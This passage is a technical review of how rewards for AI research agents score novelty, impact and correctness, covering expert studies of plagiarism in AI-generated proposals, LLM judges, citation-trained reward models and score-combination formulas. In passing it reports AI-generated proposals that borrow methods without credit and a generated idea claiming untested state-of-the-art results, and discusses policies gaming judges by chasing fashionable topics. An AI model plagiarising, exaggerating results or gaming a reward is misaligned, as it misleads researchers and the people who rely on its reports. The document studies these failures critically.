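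These copies were also easier to detect than the ones a research agent is likely to produce, because each came from a single paper. To study real proposals, Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from the pipeline above, and 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to showcase their systems. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for one that matched one or two existing papers step by step. A score of 4 meant the document had taken a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit.

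Eighteen of the 50 documents scored 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the 18 cases, or 24% of all the documents. They could not reach some of the other authors, and some disagreed and lowered the score. Every document with a score of 5 had already passed an automated check of the kind described above.

In one confirmed case, which closely resembles the toy example, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" matched a 2023 paper on measuring the uncertainty of language models. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" appeared in the proposal as a "resonance graph". Si and colleagues had published the proposal as one of four examples, and their expert reviewers had not noticed the match.

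The 24% is a shaky estimate of how common such borrowing is. Experts told to find plagiarism may be too ready to see it, and they chose three of the five proposals offered on their topic. The study also had no human-written proposals, so nobody knows how many of those would fail the same inspection. But the confirmed cases show that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of novelty.

### Splitting a proposal into ideas

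A proposal that takes one part from each of three papers may not closely resemble any of them as a whole. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* deals with this by splitting the finished proposal into "atomic" ideas, each a single thing that one phase of the project proposes, and separating these from the plans for carrying them out. The reward pipeline uses a short keyword phrase to retrieve one related paper for each idea. GPT-4.1, acting as an experienced grant reviewer, then compares the idea with that paper. It gives a "precedence" score from 1, for a rehash of existing work, to 5, for a groundbreaking idea, so a high score means little precedent.

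The proposal's precedence is the average over its ideas. Relevance to the research problem is also an average, but feasibility is the lowest score of any phase, since one impossible phase can sink a project. The reward gives the three equal weight:

R = (precedence + feasibility + relevance) / 3

Averaging precedence scores can rank a proposal with one groundbreaking idea and three routine ones below a proposal with four moderately new ideas. The first might score 5, 2, 2 and 2, for an average of 2.75, while the second would average 3. Most good projects probably look more like the first. Splitting a proposal into ideas also misses any novelty in combining familiar ideas for the first time. Because the method retrieves only one paper for each idea, it depends even more on the search than the ten-paper check does.

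The wording of the scale is also a problem, because a score of 4 stands for an idea with the potential to advance the field, which is a judgement about importance. If the reward has its own term for impact, this precedence score will count some of the same quality twice, and the coefficient on novelty will understate what the designer is rewarding.

The developers used the reward to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to write research proposals from the titles of grants awarded by the US National Science Foundation. The real proposals are not public, so GPT-5.1 reconstructed a reference proposal for each grant from its abstract and later publications. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the model's proposal or the reference was more original, after seeing the closest retrieved paper for each. The untrained 8B model won 2.5% of these comparisons and GPT-4.1 won 12.2%. After training,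 the 8B model won 56.3% and the 14B model won 68.7%. The 8B model's proposals also covered a wider range of research approaches, rising from about 5.2 to 6.6 on a measure that equals 7 when seven approaches are equally common.

Those results support the precedence score only as far as GPT-5.1 is a good judge of originality. Two researchers checked a sample of its comparisons and agreed with about 72% of them. They agreed with each other on 13 of the 15 comparisons they both judged. That is respectable for a small sample, but they checked the judge from the final evaluation, not the precedence scores from training. The training and evaluation judges also had similar instructions, since both asked for more than a recombination or rehash of known work. A policy that learned to satisfy the training judge would therefore tend to do well with the evaluation judge.

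### Language models and experts

When a method ends in a language model's opinion, the designer needs to know whether experts would agree, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviewers, language models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and pay too little attention to novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari and colleagues tested the judges directly. They studied research questions rather than full proposals because judging a proposal also requires assessing its method and its chances of success.

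One benchmark contains 1,434 research questions from 746 computer-science papers published since January 2025. A language model reconstructed each question from its paper, and human checkers approved all 50 of the questions they sampled. Each model under test read the papers behind a question and wrote five questions of its own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, for non-obviousness and for how well it addressed a gap in the literature. A model won a comparison if its best question scored higher than the reconstructed one.

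Both judges preferred GPT-5.5 on non-obviousness in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw all the questions together. Comparison is often recommended over absolute scoring. *MindFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares each idea against a reference idea because absolute scores from a language model are noisy and barely separate the candidates. Comparison did produce fewer ties here. Two experts tested whether it also produced better judgements by comparing GPT-5.5's best question with the authors' question in 50 cases, without knowing which was which.

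| Evaluator | GPT-5.5 less obvious | Authors less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts and the language models came to opposite conclusions. The scoring rule makes it hard to tell whether language models are biased towards machine-written questions, because each comparison included five questions from GPT-5.5 and only one from the authors. A judge that ranked the six at random, without ties, would put at least one of GPT-5.5's questions above the authors' question 83% of the time. Gemini did so 79% of the time across the whole benchmark, a figure that a judge with no preference could have produced.

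The rates of agreement are more damaging. Two evaluators will sometimes agree by chance, and we can calculate how often from the table above. Expert 1 and Gemini, for example, would agree in about 19% of cases (0.14 × 0.82 + 0.78 × 0.08 + 0.08 × 0.10) if their verdicts were unrelated.

| Pair | Actual agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% |
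| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

The language models agreed with the experts only two to four percentage points more often than chance. The experts agreed with each other only 11 points more often than chance, and with 50 cases, part of that margin could be luck. These judges' scores for non-obviousness are therefore very weak evidence of what an expert would think, and expert opinion is itself a noisy target.

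A more specific question worked better. The experts had complained that many generated questions were narrow, amounting to a small change to one of the source papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the judges to rate how closely each question was tied to a single paper, dataset or metric, from 0 (broad) to 3 (very narrow). Gemini gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47. The models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.55, even though each model was again scored on its best question out of five. Gemini's ratings of non-obviousness had not matched the experts' views, but it could apparently detect narrowness once the prompt named it. This favours scoring several concrete signs of unoriginality over asking for one overall rating of novelty.

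### Ratings before and after the experiment

Human ratings could instead be the basis for the reward, either directly or as data for a reward model. In the largest test of such ratings, Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 specialists in natural language processing to write one idea each, and matched these by topic with 49 ideas generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A researcher also picked the best 49 ideas by hand from the same pool of AI ideas to form a third group, which shared 17 ideas with the first AI group. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews.

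The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. The hand-picked AI ideas scored 5.81. The reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the difference could be due to chance. The human ideas were probably not the specialists' best, since 37 of the 49 specialists thought of theirs after joining the study.

The ratings were also unreliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and used one half to pick out the best and worst quarter of ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their best language-model evaluator reached 53%. It scored 71% at distinguishing accepted from rejected conference papers, perhaps because the summaries it read still showed the papers' results. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility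 (0.10). A reward model trained on such scores would learn to give high scores to ideas that sound new, whether or not anyone could carry them out.

A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ideas to 43 researchers, one each, to carry out. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

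| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference was not significant.

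Effectiveness scores fell because reviewers could now see the results. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since the methods had stayed the same and running an experiment does not change which papers came before it. New publications in the meantime are unlikely to explain it, because they would have affected the human ideas too, and the novelty score for those barely moved. Most likely, reviewers give an untested idea some credit for its promise. The review form encouraged this, since reviewers had to judge whether the idea "brings fresh insights" as well as whether it differed from existing work.

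Novelty ratings given before the experiment also did not predict the ratings given afterwards. The correlation was −0.02 for the AI ideas and −0.08 for the human ones. With so few projects, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4, and noise in both sets of reviews would make any relationship look weaker than it is. Still, a designer who weights early novelty ratings heavily is assuming that they predict later ratings, and the only direct test in these studies found no evidence that they do.

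Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, wrote the ideas in both of Si and colleagues' studies and most of the documents that Gupta and Pruthi examined. Newer models may copy less, and their ideas may lose less of their appeal after execution. The executed ideas were also narrow in scope, since all of them concerned ways of prompting language models. But the link between early and late ratings was weak for human-written ideas too, so the weakness is at least partly due to reviewers and will not disappear with a better generator. The language-model evaluators that Si and colleagues tested are as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the judges that Sinhahajari and colleagues tested are from 2026.

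This suggests a modest role for novelty in a reward given before any experiment is run. The score is reliable only for rejecting ideas when the search finds a precedent. If the search finds none, the score should treat the idea's novelty as unrefuted and give little or no extra credit for seeming more original than similar ideas. Neither language models nor experts can measure such differences well, and rewarding them could push training towards trivial novelty. If the agent later runs the experiment, the designer can score novelty again, because a reviewer can then see the method as built.

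## Measuring impact

Research impact takes too long to appear for a training run to use it, so designers usually estimate it in two steps. They first choose citations as a proxy, because databases record them for millions of papers and each one shows that somebody at least noticed the work. An agent's new idea has no citations yet, so they then train a model on older papers to predict which ideas would attract them. The score I in the reward is that prediction, and it can be wrong because citations misrepresent impact or because the model mispredicts citations.

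### Making citation counts comparable

Raw citation counts make bad training labels, for three reasons.

Fields differ in size and in how many references a typical paper has, so an ordinary paper in a busy field can collect more citations than an outstanding one in a small field. A model trained on raw citation counts would learn to favor the busy field.

Older papers have had more time to collect citations. Dividing a paper's citation count by its age only partly corrects for this, because citations don't arrive at a steady rate.

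The third problem is that citations have a heavy tail, meaning that a few papers receive most of them. Suppose ten papers have 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 20 and 454 citations. The mean is 50, and nine of the ten are below it. If a model were trained to predict these counts by minimizing squared error, nearly all of the error would come from the last paper. Designers avoid this by having the model predict which of two papers has more citations, or which of a few citation bins a paper belongs in, instead of the exact count. One 2026 study used the first approach and another used the second, and both then trained an idea generator on the result.

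### A judge trained on pairs of papers

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 2.1 million arXiv preprints published through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date to control for field and age. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

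The judge is a language model that reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them and names the paper it expects to have more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, they showed each pair twice with the order swapped and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so a model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%. These are the results for the larger of their two main judges, which has 30 billion parameters:

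| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Which submission reviewers at the ICLR conference rated higher | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Which paper got more online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

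The best model without this training, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81.6% on the first test. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the trained judge's lead of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. The trained judge was ahead in mathematics and physics but behind in computer science, at 83.5% compared with 87.5%. Still, the training made a small open model much better at the task, and a small judge is useful when a training run needs many comparisons.

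To test whether the judge had merely memorised which papers became famous, Tong and colleagues evaluated it only on papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the model they had started from. Training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. They also ran two controlled comparisons, one on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science academic, and the other on 245 pairs with similar topics, as measured by embeddings. Training still improved both main judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the judges had not just learned to recognise prestigious groups or broad topics.

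All these tests are easier than the judge's task when it provides the reward. In the first test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The ICLR pairs came from the top and bottom tenth of submissions. During training, the judge has to rank several ideas that one policy wrote for the same prompt, and these will usually be much more alike.

### Rewarding an idea for beating its neighbours

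Tong and colleagues then trained a generator to read the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and propose a follow-up. The generator writes a group of G ideas, the judge compares every idea with every other, and the reward is the idea's win rate:

r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) Σ s(i, j)

The sum runs over all the other ideas j, and s(i, j) is 1 if idea i wins the comparison and 0 if it loses. They used G = 8, which gives 28 comparisons. An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or 0.71.

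A round-robin like this suits a judge that can compare ideas but has no absolute scale. Its drawback is that the rewards don't reflect the quality of the group as a whole. Every comparison produces exactly one win, so the mean reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. If the judge ranks the eight ideas without contradictions, their rewards are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The top idea then has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.33, or about 1.5, whether it is a breakthrough or only slightly better than seven poor ideas.

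This stage used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy. After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 seed papers from the training period and 83.0% of 200 later ones. For the smaller generator, the figures were 76.5% and 76.0%. The larger generator's average win rate against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30.3% to 54.2%, although the generator still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

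Most of this improvement may come from qualities that language models rate highly in an abstract even without citation training. Tong and colleagues also trained the larger generator with the same small judge before the judge's citation training, and that generator won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons, where an even contest would give 50%. A judge that had never been trained on citation labels was therefore enough to gain 23 of the 31.5 points on the first set of papers.

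A panel of three language models chose the winners, rather than citation counts. The same three models also served as the rivals, and the panel used the prompt that had supplied the reward: "Which of these two papers has the higher citation count?" The panel was right on 84.4% of the real pairs, which supports using it, but those papers, unlike the trained model's output, did not come from training on such comparisons.

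### Citations per year in five bins

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, published in September, used absolute labels. They sampled 100,000 computer-science papers from 2010 to 2024 and had a language model extract from each one a research goal and a description of the idea, leaving out the results. They then divided the paper's citations by its age in years and assigned it to one of five bins:

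| Bin | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or very low | Up to 0.32 | 0 |
| Low | 0.32 to 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

The bins correct for age and reduce the effect of the heavy tail, but they don't correct for field. A paper on language models and one on database theory have the same thresholds because both count as computer science.

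The reward model takes the goal and the idea and predicts the bin. It predicted the exact bin for 48.0% of test papers and was within one bin for 90.6%. GPT-5, without training for this task, was exactly right for 27.7% and within one bin for 75.3%. Since the bins were nearly equal in size, always guessing the same one would be right about 21% of the time.

Kale and colleagues used half of the papers to train this reward model and the other half to train the generator, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes an idea for a given research goal. They first fine-tuned the generator to imitate the ideas in real papers, then applied a variant of GRPO with groups of four. For evaluation, they gave three language models the goal, the real paper's idea and citation bin, and the generated idea, and used them to judge whether the generated idea's expected contribution was at least comparable to that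 of the real one. The table shows what percentage of the roughly 7,500 generated ideas passed.

| Evaluator | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority of the three | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators rated the ideas written after reinforcement learning higher, and that agreement is the best evidence in the study. The percentages mean very little, since GPT-5.1 rated 20% of one set of ideas as impactful and GPT-4.1 rated 82% of the same set as impactful. Because GPT-5.1's ratings were nearly always negative and GPT-4.1's were usually positive, the majority vote mostly matches the rating from GPT-4o, the oldest of the three. The apparent harm from fine-tuning also comes from GPT-4o alone, since the other two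 evaluators' ratings improved slightly.

The evaluators also had to consider novelty, feasibility, technical soundness and specificity, so an idea could pass by being more detailed. Kale and colleagues describe the later ideas as more concrete and closer to an implementation. That may well be an improvement, but it is not a measure of impact. Nobody carried out any of the ideas in either study, and no researcher has had the chance to cite one.

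### Do impact ratings follow later research?

One small study compared a language model's opinion of impact with what researchers went on to publish. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had Llama-3.3-70B write 200 ideas, 100 of them with access to literature from before June 2023 and 100 without. He used embeddings to match each idea to papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, and scored each matching paper as

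h = 0.6c + 0.4v

where c is the citation count rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or zero if nothing matches.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas' expected impact. Among the ideas written with access to literature, these ratings had a correlation of −0.22 with the scores, so the ideas that looked more impactful tended to do slightly worse. For the 100 ideas written without literature, the correlation was −0.15, which could be chance. Qwen3-32B also rated these 100 ideas higher on average, although their average score was 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the rest.

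The study's impact measure has faults of its own, so the results don't establish that language models get impact backwards. As Jiang acknowledges, an idea that nobody else pursued scores zero, which penalises real originality. Llama's training data ran to December 2023 and may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. Citation counts are also heavy-tailed, so rescaling by the most cited paper pushes almost every other c close to zero. The median score of the literature-based ideas was 0.403, which is almost certainly 0.4 for the conference and next to nothing for citations. Although the stated weights favour citations 60 to 40, a typical idea's score therefore depends almost entirely on the conference. The study does show that an evaluator's high rating for impact can't be taken as a forecast of uptake until somebody checks it.

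### What else a citation rewards

Citations also depend on how popular the topic is, how well known the authors are and how well they present the work, so a reward model trained on citations can learn to reward these factors.

A paper's topic seems to matter a great deal. Kale and colleagues tested simple classifiers based only on which words appear in a text. The best one put 34.5% of papers in the right bin from the research goal alone, and adding the proposed idea raised this only to 36.2%.

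This is a serious problem for training. GRPO compares ideas written for the same goal, so any part of the reward that depends only on the goal cancels out. The policy is affected only by how the reward model ranks solutions to the same goal, and the 48.0% accuracy doesn't show how well it does that. Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different goals, but their own dataset has one idea per goal, so their reward model was never trained on two solutions to the same problem with different outcomes.

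In Tong and colleagues' set-up, the effect of topic doesn't cancel out, because the prompt allows the generator to move to other tasks and domains. The generator can therefore raise its win rate by steering each follow-up towards a fashionable topic. Some of this is legitimate, since topics are popular partly because they matter. But an agent that always chooses popular topics contributes least to the topics that most need work.

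Author reputation is less of a threat, because neither reward model is given authors' names. It still affects the labels, and a model could learn it indirectly from the topics and phrasing that well-known groups favour. But reputation is unlikely to explain most of what Tong and colleagues' judge learned, given the pairs linked to the same academic.

Presentation is the easiest of the three for a policy to change. Tong and colleagues' judge reads abstracts, which normally report results and promote the work, while an untested idea has no results to report. Kale and colleagues removed results from their training descriptions and told the generator not to claim any. But one of the ideas they showcase, a method for detecting faked faces, is described as achieving state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets. Nobody had tested the method, and the prompt had banned that phrase, yet the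 evaluators judged the idea impactful. One example can't show how common this is, but it shows how a reward for impact could train a policy to exaggerate.

### Novel work is recognised late

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over all future years:

I(p) = Σ E[c_t(p)]

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations in year t. Their labels, however, count only the citations so far. The newest training papers had had about a year to collect them, and the 2025 papers between roughly 7 and 19 months. Matching the dates within a pair makes the comparison fair only if good papers gain recognition at the same speed.

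Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured the novelty of 661,643 research articles published in 2001, across all fields, using the journals in each reference list. A paper counts as novel if it cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scores higher if the two journals are normally far apart. Only 11% of the papers made any new combination. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its subject, then followed its citations for 15 years, controlling for field, number of references and number of authors.

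After 15 years, the odds that a highly novel paper was among the 1% most cited in its field were 57% higher than for a paper with no new combinations. The odds were lower than for such a paper when citations were counted for less than three years, and the advantage became clear only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers had a significant advantage only after nine years. One highly novel paper, on a microscope that images brain tissue slice by slice, came out in 2004 and did not reach the top 1% in biology until 2012.

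An illustrative pair of papers shows what this does to the labels:

| Window | Conventional paper | Novel paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 citations (10 a year) | 2 citations (1 a year) |
| 7 years | 42 citations (6 a year) | 68 citations (9.7 a year) |

Tong and colleagues' rule would label the conventional paper as better after two years and the novel paper as better after seven. In Kale and colleagues' bins, the novel paper moves from low to medium. A reward model trained on the two-year labels learns to give novel papers lower scores, so the impact term partly cancels any weight the designer gives novelty elsewhere in the reward.

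Much of the late recognition comes from outside the paper's own field. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited in other fields, but no significant advantage in their home field even after 15 years. A judge that compares papers within a subfield would still count those outside citations, but only if the comparison happened after they had accumulated.

Highly novel papers were more likely than other papers to end up in the most cited tenth, but also in the least cited tenth. A reward based on a single predicted bin can undervalue such risky ideas. Suppose an idea has a 60% chance of landing in the lowest bin and a 40% chance of landing in the highest. Its most likely bin earns 0 on Kale and colleagues' scale, while a safe idea certain to land in the second-lowest bin earns 1.25. The risky idea's expected reward is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so a reward based on expected value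 would favor it.

One remedy is to train only on papers old enough to have been recognised, but with a 15-year window, a model would learn taste in machine learning from papers published around 2011, and much of what mattered then no longer does. Wang and colleagues' measure also captures only one kind of novelty, and papers from 2001 may have gained recognition more slowly than papers do now. In a fast-moving field, the right window is probably shorter than theirs, but none of these studies measured it.

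### Other signals of impact

A designer can avoid using citations by rewarding the size of an improvement on a task that people care about. This needs no forecast if the agent has already run the experiment. Dividing the gain over the best earlier method by the standard deviation of existing results makes gains comparable across tasks. For example, a 3-point gain on a benchmark where results have a standard deviation of 6 counts as 0.5. Somebody still has to decide which tasks are worth improving.

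A model can predict the improvement from an idea that nobody has tested. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in language processing. Both ideas in a pair address the same benchmark, so the popularity of the problem doesn't affect the comparison. The label is a measured outcome, available as soon as somebody runs the experiment. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs picked the idea with the better result 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that explained its reasoning first reached 71.35%. The results within each pair differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations, so these figures don't apply to closely matched ideas.

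Adoption is closer than citation to what impact means, because a researcher who builds on a method or installs software has gained something from it, while a citation may be a passing mention. Kale and colleagues suggest software adoption, reproducibility and clinical relevance as future signals, but they did not test them. Adoption also comes late, and rewarding it would favour tools over theory.

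Experts could forecast impact instead, but their record so far is discouraging. In Si and colleagues' studies, reviewers' expectations of how well AI-generated ideas would work fell by almost two points out of ten once they saw the results. Forecasts might be better on narrower questions, such as whether a method will beat a named baseline, because a designer can check the answers and give more weight to forecasters who are usually right.

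The best argument for citations is that no other signal supplies as much data. Si and colleagues collected only a few hundred expert reviews of untested ideas, and Mule and colleagues got 11,488 pairs from every language-processing leaderboard with at least two entries on a large public site. Using citations, Tong and colleagues had 720,341 pairs, and their judges kept improving as they added data. Kale and colleagues estimate that extracting the goals and ideas from 100,000 papers costs about $75.

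More citation data reduces noise but not bias. If early citations undervalue novel work, a model trained on more of them will undervalue it more consistently. A citation-trained judge is therefore easiest to defend when it chooses between untested ideas on the same problem and its labels come from papers that have had several years to be noticed. Once an experiment has been run, its measured effect on a task chosen for its importance is better evidence of impact than a forecast of its citations.

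## Combining the three scores into one number

The designer still has to combine the scores for novelty, correctness and impact into one reward. Most designers add them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default for rubric rewards, with a weighted sum if some criteria matter more than others. Adding the scores lets enough novelty make up for any lack of correctness, which is implausible as a standard for research. Other formulas limit how much novelty can compensate, and switching to one of them can change which paper gets the highest reward even if every score stays the same.

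| Form | Formula | Trade it assumes | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w_n N + w_c C + w_i I | A loss on one score is made good by a fixed gain on another | Every plausible output is acceptable on all three scores |
| Product | N × C × I | Halving one score cancels a doubling of another | Each score has a true zero, and a zero makes the work worthless |
| Minimum | min(N, C, I) | None: only the weakest score counts | The three scales are comparable and the scores are fairly precise |
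| Gate | (N + I) / 2 if C ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | None below the line, free trade above it | Failure is clear-cut and easy to check |
| Penalty | (N + I) / 2 − λ × max(0, 0.5 − C) | Each unit of shortfall has a price, λ | A small defect is tolerable and a large one is not |

Suppose that an agent has written four papers. Paper A is a safe tweak to a known method, B an odd recombination of ideas, C a fashionable claim and D a balanced result. The scores are illustrative, and the penalty column uses λ = 2. (In the formulas, C still stands for correctness.)

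| Paper | Novelty | Correctness | Impact | Mean | Product | Minimum | Gate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.071 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.533 | 0.095 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.95 | **0.550** | 0.114 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.425 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | **0.125** | **0.50** | **0.500** | **0.500** |

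The mean picks the fashionable claim and puts the balanced result joint last. All four of the other forms pick the balanced result.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

Changing the weights doesn't help paper D, which scores 0.50 whether the largest weight is on novelty, correctness or impact. With a weight of 0.6 on novelty and 0.2 on each of the others, B scores highest with 0.70. Moving the 0.6 to correctness puts A first with 0.68, and moving it to impact puts C first with 0.71.

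No other non-negative weights would rank D first either. Papers A, B and C average 0.50 on novelty, 0.53 on correctness and 0.55 on impact, which is at least as good as D on every component. So under any weights, their average score is at least as high as D's, and the best of the three scores at least as high as that average. D can't tie for first place, because its score equals the average only if all the weight is on novelty, and then B scores well above D.

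Yet each of the other papers is worse than D on at least one component, so D belongs to the Pareto front, the set of outputs that cannot be improved on one component without loss on another. Maximising a weighted sum finds only the points where the front bulges outwards. Outputs with equal reward lie on a plane, and choosing the best output means pushing that plane towards higher reward until it touches the last point. D sits in a dent between the other three, so the plane always passes D before it reaches the last point.

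*CRAFT* (2026), a paper on tuning prompts, credits this result to Das and Dennis (1997). *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies it to training language models and proposes varying the weights during training as a remedy. According to *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), if the whole front curves inward, a weighted sum ends up at the extremes whatever the weights are.

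This can make tuning frustrating. Suppose a designer with equal weights sees too many fashionable claims and changes the weights to 0.35 for novelty, 0.35 for correctness and 0.30 for impact. B, the badly supported recombination, now wins. The designer then moves 0.05 from novelty to correctness, and A, the safe tweak, wins. Small adjustments switch the winner from one extreme paper to another, and the balanced paper never wins.

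This argument applies only if the front has a dent. If D had scored 0.60 on everything, equal weights would have picked it, and the sum would have been a good choice. Nobody seems to have measured the shape of the front for research papers. It could easily differ between fields, and between an agent that can do several things well at once and one that can't.

### Products and minimums

When the scores are multiplied, a given increase adds most to the product if it goes to the lowest score. For paper B, raising correctness by 0.01 adds 0.0038 to the product, while raising novelty by 0.01 adds only 0.0010. The equal-weight mean rises by the same amount in both cases. A designer can still weight the scores differently in a product by raising each to a power. For example, N × C² × I counts correctness twice.

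Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the product a precise meaning. They wanted a model's answers to be both helpful and harmless, and they treated each score as the probability that an answer is good in that respect. If r_i is the reward model's score for property i, and r_i^ref is its score for a reference answer that is good enough, the combined reward is

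R = Σ log σ(r_i − r_i^ref)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, in this case the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so R is highest for answers that are likely to be good in every respect.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has 45% on one and 99% on the other. Adding the raw scores gives a tie, because the raw score rises as much between 90% and 99% as between 45% and about 90%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the combined reward clearly favours the answer that is likely to be good on both. When they trained a small model this way, an outside evaluator model found that helpfulness and harmlessness together improved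 more than with raw scores. This held however tightly they restricted the model's drift from its starting point.

The derivation assumes that, for a given answer, the judgements on the two properties are independent. That is doubtful for research, since a reviewer who thinks a result is false will usually rate its impact lower too. A language model's probabilities can also be too extreme to multiply usefully. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* notes that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a product of such numbers is close to a pass/fail test that requires an answer to do well on every property.

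The more basic problem is that a product needs scores with a true zero. Suppose judges rated the four papers from 1 to 5, and the designer converted the ratings to scores by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so the lowest rating became 0. Dividing by 5 is just as natural, but it turns the lowest rating into 0.2. Paper D's scores then become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, with a product of 0.216, while paper C's become 0.44, 0.52 and 0.96, with a product of 0.220. Paper C, the fashionable claim, now ranks above paper D, although no judge changed a rating. The equal-weight mean and the minimum each rank the papers the same way under both conversions.

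The minimum has other weaknesses. It treats a 0.5 for novelty as being as bad as a 0.5 for correctness, but the two are hardly comparable when one score comes from a literature search and the other from rerunning code. It also ignores the two higher scores, so a paper with 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 gets no more than paper D. And if one of the three judges is noisy, the ratings it sets too low by chance will often decide the reward.

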